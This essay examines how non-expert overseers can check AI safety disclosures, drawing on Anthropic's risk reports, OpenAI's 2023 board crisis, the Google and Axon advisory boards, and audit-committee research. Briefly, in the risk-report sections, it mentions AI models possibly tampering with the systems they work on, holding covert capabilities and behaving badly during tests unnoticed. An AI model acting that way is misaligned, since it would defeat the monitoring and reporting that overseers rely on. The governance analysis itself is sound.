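# Designing AI safety disclosures that small non-expert overseers can check

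## What safety disclosures are and who has to check them

A safety disclosure is any document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer reports on the safety of its systems, whether to the public or only to the people who supervise it. Large developers now publish them regularly, partly by choice and partly because of new laws. For example, OpenAI (2026) issued one in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. Some of the readers with the most power to act on a disclosure are overseers with no technical staff. An overseer is a person or body with some power over a developer and a duty to use it, such as a nonprofit board, a small regulator or a foundation that funds AI work in the public interest.

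On 14 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a risk report, a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risk from all its models is. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives its length as 186 pages. Suppose that a part-time director, a lawyer by profession, has to decide before the next board meeting whether to object to the report. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than six hours. The main conclusion is easy to find. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models tamper with the systems they work on from "very low" in February to "low", and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The reasoning is harder to follow. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows an argument about misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's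 intentions) in eight numbered claims, two of them split into four parts each. The first claim is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The decision to go ahead needs approval from the board and the trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the same risk anyway. Otherwise, a director who objects must do so on their own initiative, and the decision stands if nobody does.

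Even practised readers can struggle with these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the August document "a rough one to fully get through" and found several of its sub-claims hard to evaluate from outside the company. He also noted that the trust had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

### The kinds of document

The oldest of these documents is the model card, which briefly describes one model's intended use, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed it in a paper published in conference proceedings in January 2019, though *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) dates the paper to 2018. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, lists the usual contents: intended uses, foreseeable misuses, performance for different groups of people and in different settings, the data behind the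 model, and ethical caveats. Mitchell's group intended the cards mostly for people deciding whether and how to use a model. Many developers adopted the form but decided for themselves what to put in it. Meta's card for its LLaMA model gave the percentage of training data from each source, but for LLaMA 2, as NTIA pointed out, Meta disclosed only a "new mix" of publicly available data.

Meta proposed the system card in February 2022. It argued that a product usually combines several models with other software, so a card for each model gives an incomplete picture of what the product does. Meta's version could explain, for example, how a system ranked posts. Leading developers now use the name for a much longer document, published with a new release, that covers the model, its safeguards and its safety tests. Those tests are mostly evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do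 or how it behaves.

A safety framework contains a developer's promises, whereas the cards contain findings. It sets out which safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches certain thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk fixed in advance. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework to September 2023 and has revised it many times; its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still shows version 3.4, from July, as the latest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its framework was out of date and began to rewrite it.

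The risk report is the newest form of safety disclosure. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried it out in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties they expected later. They published it with one review by colleagues and another by METR, an outside assessor (an independent expert body that examines a developer's safety claims). The first regular one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, was a little over 100 pages long. In it, Anthropic explained that a risk report, unlike a system card, covers all the company's models together, including those that only staff use, assesses the safeguards as well as the models, and gives an overall rating for each kind of risk.

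That difference in scope matters to an overseer. The August risk report discussed Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic's staff used heavily. Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases a model, so someone who read only system cards would have learned nothing about Model 2. But a risk report is always somewhat out of date. The August one described the situation as of 15 July.

The last kind of disclosure is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework called for something similar, an "affirmative case" on misalignment, once a model crossed a certain threshold. The numbered claims in the August risk report are built in much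 the same way, so the boundary between risk reports and safety cases is blurry in practice.

| Document | What the developer sets out | Main readers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's use, tests and limits | Users and other developers | With the model |
| System card | A model, its safeguards and its safety tests | Researchers, press, regulators, customers | With a release |
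| Safety framework | Which capabilities trigger which safeguards | Staff, board, regulators, public | Once, then revised at irregular intervals |
| Risk report | How large the risk from all the models is | Board or trust, staff, public | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
| Safety case | Why one system is safe enough for one use | Whoever takes the decision | Before the decision |

### Three overseers

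A nonprofit board or trust is the overseer closest to the developer. Its members usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. They can see documents that the public cannot, and the organisation can pay for advice if they insist on it, but the staff who brief them are often the staff whose work they are checking. Their own expertise tends to lie elsewhere, sometimes by design. Anthropic (2026) describes its trust's members as chosen for expertise across many areas and holding no shares in the company. In July 2026 the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve. A trustee from a field like that can follow an argument closely and still be unable to tell whether a test for covert abilities was a good one. OpenAI's 2025 framework also puts specialists below the board. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or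 rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

A small regulator, such as a state agency with a handful of technology officials, has full-time staff, but they rarely work on only one company. Its budget comes from a legislature and is hard to raise mid-year. It can seldom match what developers pay engineers, so it may have lawyers and investigators but nobody who has ever run an evaluation. Unless a law gives it more access, it reads the public version of a report, without whatever the developer has redacted.

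By contrast, a public-interest funder, typically a foundation, may easily afford an outside opinion but has little time, because one programme officer can be looking after dozens of grants. Contact with the developer's staff depends on goodwill or the terms of the grant agreement. The officer also pays most attention to a grant when it begins or comes up for renewal, which may not be when the developer publishes a disclosure.

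### Four questions to ask of a claim

Few of these readers could judge a risk report as a whole. They can do better by taking one claim at a time and asking four separate questions about it, in order of difficulty:

1. Presence: is the claim there at all?
2. Agreement: does it agree with the rest of the record, meaning the developer's other statements, earlier reports and published promises?
3. Match: does it match the underlying evidence, such as test results and logs?
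4. Sufficiency: is that evidence enough to support it?

A layperson can check presence and agreement without help. Checking match requires access to the developer's records or to the people who keep them. Judging sufficiency mostly requires an expert.

Overseers need no training in machine learning to notice that a section is missing from a disclosure. They can compare the document with a list of what it should contain. Anthropic's policy provides such a list for its own risk reports. It commits the company to give evaluation results for each model in scope, the safeguards in place, noteworthy changes to those safeguards since the last report, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. An overseer can check for these in an afternoon. Gaps in the list itself also deserve notice. Mowshowitz thought it odd that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of the core risks in its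 August report, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

A reader can test whether two statements agree by comparing them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, did this in a follow-up letter to Anthropic about incidents during the company's own tests. Anthropic said that the earliest incident dated from April 2026 and that it began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July. From these dates, the office calculated that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. It also noted that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz compared the same delay with one of the report's reassurances, that routine monitoring of transcripts would reveal a model behaving badly on a large scale. These comparisons required only a calendar and two documents. They don't prove that the monitoring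 is poor now, but they give a director a precise question to put to management.

Checking for agreement has a limit, because a record can be consistent and still wrong. In the summary of its February report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against biological weapons. These are automatic classifiers meant to block a model from helping somebody build one. A careful outsider would have found the claim present and in line with the company's framework. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported after the August disclosure that the filters had not run on some 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. An overseer could have caught this earlier by asking which traffic the filters covered and seeing the answer in the logs. This is a question of match, which a layperson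 can ask and whose answer they can understand, but only if somebody inside has to produce the records.

Lay readers mostly can't judge whether a disclosure adequately supports its conclusions. The February report devoted about five pages to the risk that AI could automate research and dramatically accelerate it, and rated that risk "very low". Anyone could read those pages in fifteen minutes, but in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, specialists who had also seen non-public material concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. They were assessing the argument, so the risk may still have been very low. METR (2026) published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to amend the public text, and advised readers to start with the original.

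Anthropic commits to a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information a safety researcher would consider important. GovAI, a research institute, describes the first condition as a very high bar in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not met that condition, so it was up to the trust to request an expert opinion.

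Laypeople can still judge some of whether the evidence is sufficient, because developers often point out the weak spots themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out having crossed its threshold for automated research, and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. In August it added that it was less confident than before that the threshold had not been crossed. A director cannot say how much confidence would be enough, but can see that it is falling and ask what result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion.

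### Drift and misrepresentation

Drift is a gradual weakening of safety practice, tests or commitments from one report to the next. Suppose a developer writes in January that outside testers had twenty working days with its new model before release. In July it writes that outside testers "had access before release", and the following January that it "works with outside testers where appropriate". No single report is alarming and each sentence may be true, but over the year a definite promise of twenty days has disappeared. Drift is mainly a failure of agreement, so a reader who keeps the old reports can find it without help.

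Not every change of wording is drift. Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds between the February and August reports, and Mowshowitz thought the new text on automated research was harder to parse but acceptable. He was more worried about the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts and so leaves out other routes to the same harm. Anthropic said the revised threshold would track the threat of concern more closely. A layperson can establish that the words changed and what they no longer cover, but has to ask someone else whether the narrower version is better.

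Misrepresentation is a statement that leads the reader to believe something the developer's own evidence does not support, whether or not anyone intended it. Imagine a system card with the sentence "Independent experts tested the model for help with biological weapons and raised no serious concerns." The experts' notes show that they had two days with an earlier version and wrote that this was too short to reach a view. They did test the model and raised no concerns, but the sentence leads the reader to believe that they cleared it. A hurried editor could produce that sentence in good faith by shortening a longer one. Whether or not it was intentional, the overseer has to get the notes and compare them with the system card.

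## What overseers were not told: failures of board oversight at AI organisations

An overseer can fail because it lacks information, because it cannot interpret the information it has, or because it understands the problem but cannot act. A better disclosure supplies the missing information and helps somewhat with interpretation, but it does not give overseers any more power to act.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, at any time. The board dismissed him on 17 November. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Most of what the public knows about the board's reasons for dismissing him comes from the people involved, many of whom testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk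 brought against the company and its leaders. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

### How news reached OpenAI's directors

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board beforehand. Helen Toner, a director who worked at a policy research centre, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took the silence as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board do its job. Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about what had happened.

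Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk (Local News Matters, 2026). But Toner and a third director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, agreed with her on this point under oath. With advance notice, the directors might well have approved the release anyway, but they could have asked which safety checks OpenAI had carried out.

The directors also learned by chance about Altman's role in the OpenAI startup fund, which invested in young AI companies. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published extracts from the depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses gave before the trial. In hers, Toner recalled that Adam D'Angelo, a director who ran the website Quora, had been at a dinner where other guests asked him how the fund worked. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it.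 This worried them because Altman was supposed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman disputes the implication. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that he testified he had held the position only temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received any money from the fund. That may well be right, and it answers the charge that he profited, but the directors complained that they had to learn about the arrangement through a dinner party.

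A third episode began in April 2023, when Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo leave it because of a conflict of interest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and also a director, gave a different reason, which was that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was making communication inside the company difficult. Toner persuaded Altman to raise this with D'Angelo first, and the matter seemed to end there. According to her deposition, she later discovered that Altman had either never spoken to D'Angelo or had discussed only Quora's use of a competitor's models. Any director could have checked whether the conversation had taken place by asking D'Angelo.

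### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models and new features before release. Several complaints against Altman concern what he said, or failed to say, about these reviews. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner accused him of repeatedly giving OpenAI's directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

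The simplest example concerns GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, describes Altman telling the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is correct, the claim failed on match because it contradicted the underlying record. A director could have found the error by counting the approvals, without understanding the enhancements.

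McCauley also testified that Altman had failed to tell the board about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a joint review. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts this deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. It would have been harder to find than the missing approvals, because a list of the joint body's decisions would not include a deployment it never reviewed. The directors would also have needed a list of everything OpenAI and Microsoft had deployed to users, and somebody to compare the two.

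The most contested case is GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the safety board. She then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth, Murati said "No". She sent the model through the review to be safe.

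Murati's inquiry is a good example of checking for agreement. Altman had attributed an opinion to a named department, and she asked the department. This required no technical knowledge, though it helped that she was a senior executive who could speak to Kwon directly. The directors learned of the exchange secondhand, from screenshots they later saw in a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director.

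Sutskever's October 2025 deposition shows how weak that evidence was when the board relied on it. He had got most of the screenshots from Murati. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He had not spoken to several other people named in the memo either, because it "didn't occur" to him. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge can be very useful but should prompt further investigation.

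Murati's testimony supports the memo on what Altman told her. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman released the model without a safety review, but Murati said she made sure it had one. A dated record of the joint body's decisions would quickly settle the question, and could have done so in 2023 before anyone lost a job.

The directors could have learned from such a record whether a review took place and how it ended, but much less about whether it was any good. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety. She described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Approval from a body whose methods are still somewhat slapdash is weak evidence that a model is safe, and directors would need an expert to judge how weak it is.

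The board tried to get more expertise. According to Heath, it considered adding one of four AI safety researchers, and Toner testified that Altman stalled and contributed to a deadlock. He generally proposed candidates with a background in commercial startups. Yet OpenAI's directors, who included the company's chief scientist and a specialist in AI policy, were already better equipped to interpret a safety review than most nonprofit boards would be. They mainly lacked a reliable account of which reviews had taken place.

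### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left in 2023. Their departures left a board whose majority was, as he put it, "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He spoke privately to the other independent-minded directors and compiled his memo at their request. He sent it only to them because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions go away, and he used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak.

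On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the document dismissing Altman. The public announcement the next day gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". By Altman's account, they told him nothing more and declined to explain. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

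Altman's removal did cause chaos. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everybody at OpenAI to work under Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, and their complaint was largely about the board's process. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, pointed out that the first signature was Murati's. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Murati said that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever also signed, because he had come to think that OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

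The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. Employees could leave together for Microsoft, which had ample money to hire them, and many also stood to gain from a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Better documents might have helped a little. A file of dated decisions and false statements, checked with the people involved, would have given the board something to show executives and Microsoft before the announcement. Screenshots that a senior colleague had shared in confidence were difficult to use this way. But even with an excellent file, employees could still have left, and the board would still have had to decide to show the file to someone.

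### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. Much of the summary supports Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the previous board had acted hastily, without notifying important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust. By its account, the directors had not been worried about whether the products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors and customers.

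Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters there had been a "significant breakdown in trust" between the old board and both Altman and Brockman (*OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Altman has called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026), and at the trial he expressed regret for "misunderstandings" with the board. When Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he answered that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

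How does the finding about product safety fit with the directors' complaints? In her deposition McCauley agreed, when a lawyer put them to her one by one, that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- the failure to add independent directors and a safety expert to the board
- Altman's statement about the three GPT-4 enhancements
- the undisclosed test in India
- the release of ChatGPT without notice
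- Altman's claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board
- his claim about legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo

Four of these concern safety reviews or releases. The directors probably thought that they could not rely on what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its products, not that any of these products was dangerous. WilmerHale could reasonably call that a loss of trust. The directors could also reasonably regard it as a safety matter, because a board cannot supervise safety without reports it can rely on.

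The finding that Altman's conduct did not *mandate* removal is also narrower than it may sound. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately given their reasons. The remaining criticisms are mostly about procedure, namely that the directors moved too quickly, checked too little and did not foresee the reaction. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

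OpenAI did not publish findings on the individual incidents. A reader of its summary cannot learn whether the joint safety body approved one enhancement or three, or what the legal department said about GPT-4 Turbo. The summary gives a conclusion and the amount of work behind it, but none of the evidence. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the episode, because in her view the firm had not told the public what really happened. McCauley had doubts about Taylor's ability to be impartial towards Altman, while Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Lawrence Summers, the other new director. In a joint statement responding to the review, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance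 to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

### What the trial settled

The trial did not resolve these disputes. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late under the statute of limitations. The jury's role was advisory, but KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims. She and the jury therefore did not need to rule on whether Altman had misled his directors, and neither the verdict nor the testimony settles that question.

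The trial improved the evidence. Before it, the public had mostly press reports based on unnamed insiders, Toner's podcast interview and OpenAI's summary. The trial added sworn testimony from Murati, who heard the disputed statement about GPT-4 Turbo herself, and text messages and memos from the time. The messages and memos deserve more weight than what witnesses with a stake in the matter recalled two or three years later.

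By November 2023 the directors had slowly pieced together all six of McCauley's matters, partly from social media and from screenshots that an executive had saved. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman, Piedmont Exedra reported. She had believed in OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, but that structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Altman was both the directors' main source of information about the company and the person they were supposed to supervise. Once they stopped trusting him, they had no other regular source.

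David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. When a lawyer for Microsoft objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer answered that he did not need to in order to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his testimony is not evidence of what Altman did. His reply to Microsoft's lawyer still seems correct, because a layperson can often tell whether someone reported a safety review truthfully without knowing whether the model was safe.

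### Google and Axon

OpenAI's directors at least had the legal authority to act. Companies have also set up advisory bodies with none.

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year to discuss topics such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included a researcher on privacy, a philosopher of information ethics and a former US deputy secretary of state, so the council did not lack expertise. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. One member withdrew, and on 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council before it had met.

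Most of the public argument was about who should sit on Google's council rather than what it could do. Google had not promised members a veto over any project or the right to see particular documents, and it could end the council whenever it liked. Even if everyone had accepted its members, the council would have known only what Google chose to present. Prospective members could have found this out before joining by asking what information the council could see and whether it could stop a project.

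Axon, the American company that makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, treated its advisers better for some years. It created an AI ethics board in 2018, and in 2019 it followed the board's recommendation not to put facial recognition on its cameras. The board later spent about a year considering a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers, and in May 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools, a much more ambitious plan than the one its advisers had just rejected.

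The board had heard of the announcement shortly beforehand and pleaded with the company to hold back. On 5 June, after widespread criticism, Axon paused the project, and the next day nine of the twelve members announced their resignations. Rick Smith, the chief executive, said he had wanted to start a public discussion and regretted that members had left before Axon could address their questions.

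This failure came mainly from the board's lack of power. The members understood the proposal well enough to vote on a smaller version of it, and they knew about the announcement before the public did. But they could only advise Axon, and when it disregarded their advice, they published their views and resigned. This may have contributed to the pause, though outside criticism was also intense. The members also lacked some information, because Axon had not brought the school plan to the board for proper review. Earlier notice would have given them more time to argue, but Axon would still have made the decision.

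### Which records would have helped

Most of the information that OpenAI's directors lacked was simple. They needed lists of releases, decisions and financial interests, which a person with no background in AI could have read. But Altman could have left an item out of a list as easily as out of a conversation. Such records are useful to a board only if whoever keeps them, such as the secretary of the safety body or the general counsel, sends them to the board directly and not through the executive whose statements they are meant to check.

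| Failure | Item that would have exposed it | Could a layperson have read it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling its board | A dated list of planned releases, sent in advance | Yes |
| Altman reportedly told the board of three approvals when there was one | The Deployment Safety Board's record of decisions | Yes, by counting |
| A GPT-4 test in India went ahead without joint review | A list of everything in users' hands, next to the record of decisions | Yes, by looking for the missing entry |
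| Altman and the general counsel gave different accounts of whether a model needed review | The legal department's advice in writing | Yes |
| The directors did not know that Altman owned the startup fund | A register of executives' outside interests | Yes |
| The directors could not tell how good the safety reviews were | The tests behind each approval, with their methods and results | Mostly no |
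| The directors could not make Altman's dismissal last | None: they lacked support among staff and at Microsoft | Does not apply |
| Google's council had no power over projects | Written terms stating what it could see and stop | Yes, before joining |
| Axon announced drones for schools after its board had rejected a smaller trial | Early notice of the plan, with the board's vote attached | Yes, but the members could not have stopped it |

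## How much overseers without expertise can do: evidence from auditing and regulation

With better records, OpenAI's directors could have counted approvals and noticed missing reviews, but they would still have struggled to tell whether a review was any good. Company directors have long had the same difficulty with financial accounts. Accounting is easier to study because serious errors often come to light later, when a company has to correct its published earnings. Researchers can therefore compare boards that had an expert with boards that did not.

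### Financial experts on audit committees

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act requires listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee, the group of directors who oversee financial reporting, includes a financial expert. It does not require them to appoint one, though people often describe it that way. Under the detailed rule from the US markets regulator, the SEC (2003), a company must either name its expert and state whether that person is independent of management, or explain why it has none.

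An audit committee's expert must understand accounting principles, internal controls and the committee's work. They must be able to assess how a company has applied those principles to its estimates and reserves, and must have worked with accounts of comparable complexity or actively supervised people who did. One person must have all of these attributes, so committee members cannot meet the requirement by pooling their expertise. The SEC also specified that naming an expert doesn't reduce the other members' duties.

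Companies responded quickly. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reports that the share of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that identified a financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% a year later. Some boards had probably just given the title to a sitting director, but nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees were also new to the board.

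The best-known evidence that experts help comes from before the Act. Agrawal and Chadha (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, compared each of 159 US companies that had restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not. Only 18% of the restating companies had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance, compared with 44% of the others. After controlling for company size and past performance, they estimated that having such a director lowered the probability of a restatement by 0.30. An ordinary company could not expect a fall of 30 percentage points, because half the companies in the sample had restated by design and an ordinary company is much less likely to restate.

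Agrawal and Chadha found no such relationship for independence. The median board in both groups had about 71% independent directors. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee*, studied a rule introduced in December 1999 by the main US stock exchanges, which required audit committees to have at least three members, all independent. Across 1,122 companies, they also found no sign that the rule had raised share prices or improved financial reporting. Independence apparently does not help directors much with finding errors in the accounts, though having no stake in the company may make them more willing to challenge its managers.

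### Did the experts cause the improvement?

Well-run companies may both avoid accounting errors and appoint better-qualified directors. Companies with an expert might then have fewer errors even if the expert did nothing to prevent them. To test this, Agrawal and Chadha checked whether companies with experts had performed better financially in earlier years, and found that these companies had not. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because profits are a poor measure of how honest or careful a company's managers are.

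A stronger test is to follow companies as they add an expert. Kim, Segal and colleagues (2012), in *The triangular relationship between audit committee characteristics, audit input and financial reporting*, compared companies that lacked an expert in 2002 but had one by 2005 with similar companies that had one throughout. Restatements fell more among the companies that added an expert, whether or not they had also started paying their auditors much more. This suggests that adding an expert reduces restatements, but there are three reasons for doubt. The law let companies explain the absence of an expert instead of hiring one, so those that hired one had partly chosen to. When the researchers dropped the matching and used all available comparison companies, the result was barely significant. And in the matched sample, the companies without an expert had been less likely to restate before they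 added one than the companies that already had one, which Kim and colleagues called surprising.

Other results are mixed. Rich (2009) examined 1,590 appointments to audit committees between 2003 and 2005 and found no overall change in reporting quality after an accounting expert joined. *Audit committee financial expertise and earnings quality* (Bilal, Chen and Komal, 2018) pooled 90 studies and found a positive relationship between the two on average, stronger for accountants than for other financial experts. Pooling the studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove any bias that most of them share.

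Investors seem to value accountants too, at least in some companies. Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, measured share prices over the three days around 702 audit committee appointments. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react to other kinds of financial expert. The gains were mostly in companies that were already well governed. Share prices reflect what investors expect an accountant to achieve, however, and those expectations may be wrong.

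An expert also needs enough standing to be heard. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, studied 29,074 company-years from 2001 to 2008. They measured standing by directors' other board seats and elite education, relative to those of the chief executive and finance chief. Financial expertise was associated with fewer serious accounting irregularities only where the committee also had high standing. Companies with such committees were between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points less likely to have an irregularity in a given year, a sizeable difference given the average rate of 2.8%.

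These studies suggest that an expert probably helps if the other directors are willing to back them, but nobody has established by how much. Even experts have modest expectations. Badolato and colleagues quote the chair of one audit committee, who considered detecting fraud "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member". An accountant can compare a company's figures with detailed common rules and rely on outside auditors who have already examined them. An expert on the board of an AI developer has far fewer common rules and much less outside auditing to rely on.

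### The duty to have a reporting system

Directors who cannot judge technical evidence can still make sure that it reaches them regularly. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, they have a legal duty to try, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company of that name. Directors can be personally liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they have one and ignore its warnings.

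The Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The court allowed a shareholder's claim to go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for the company. According to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight in Wake of Boeing*, courts have since applied the same principles to cases about a drug company's compliance with federal rules and a car parts company's financial reporting.

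Boeing's board is a clearer example of what happens without regular reports. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued the directors, and the judge let the main claim proceed (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). Her account of the facts comes from the shareholders' complaint and the documents attached to it. No trial tested those facts, because the directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

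By this account, none of the board's five committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. From the development of the 737 MAX until regulators grounded it in 2019, the committee never discussed the plane's safety. A director who retired in 2011 had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

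Few Boeing directors could have found the flaw in the 737 MAX's software. But they could have asked for regular reports on what safety regulators were finding, which would have given them reason to worry. In 2015 Boeing had thirteen pending or potential enforcement cases over issues such as quality control and manufacturing errors. That December it agreed to pay $12 million in fines, and up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. A lawyer or banker on the board could have tracked these numbers from meeting to meeting. We can't know whether that would have led the board to ask about the 737 MAX.

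The case also gives directors a self-interested reason to keep good minutes. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights the court's view that if the documents Boeing handed over contained nothing to clear the directors on some point, it could infer that no such evidence existed. So if the board's records contained no discussion of safety, the court could assume at that stage that there had been none.

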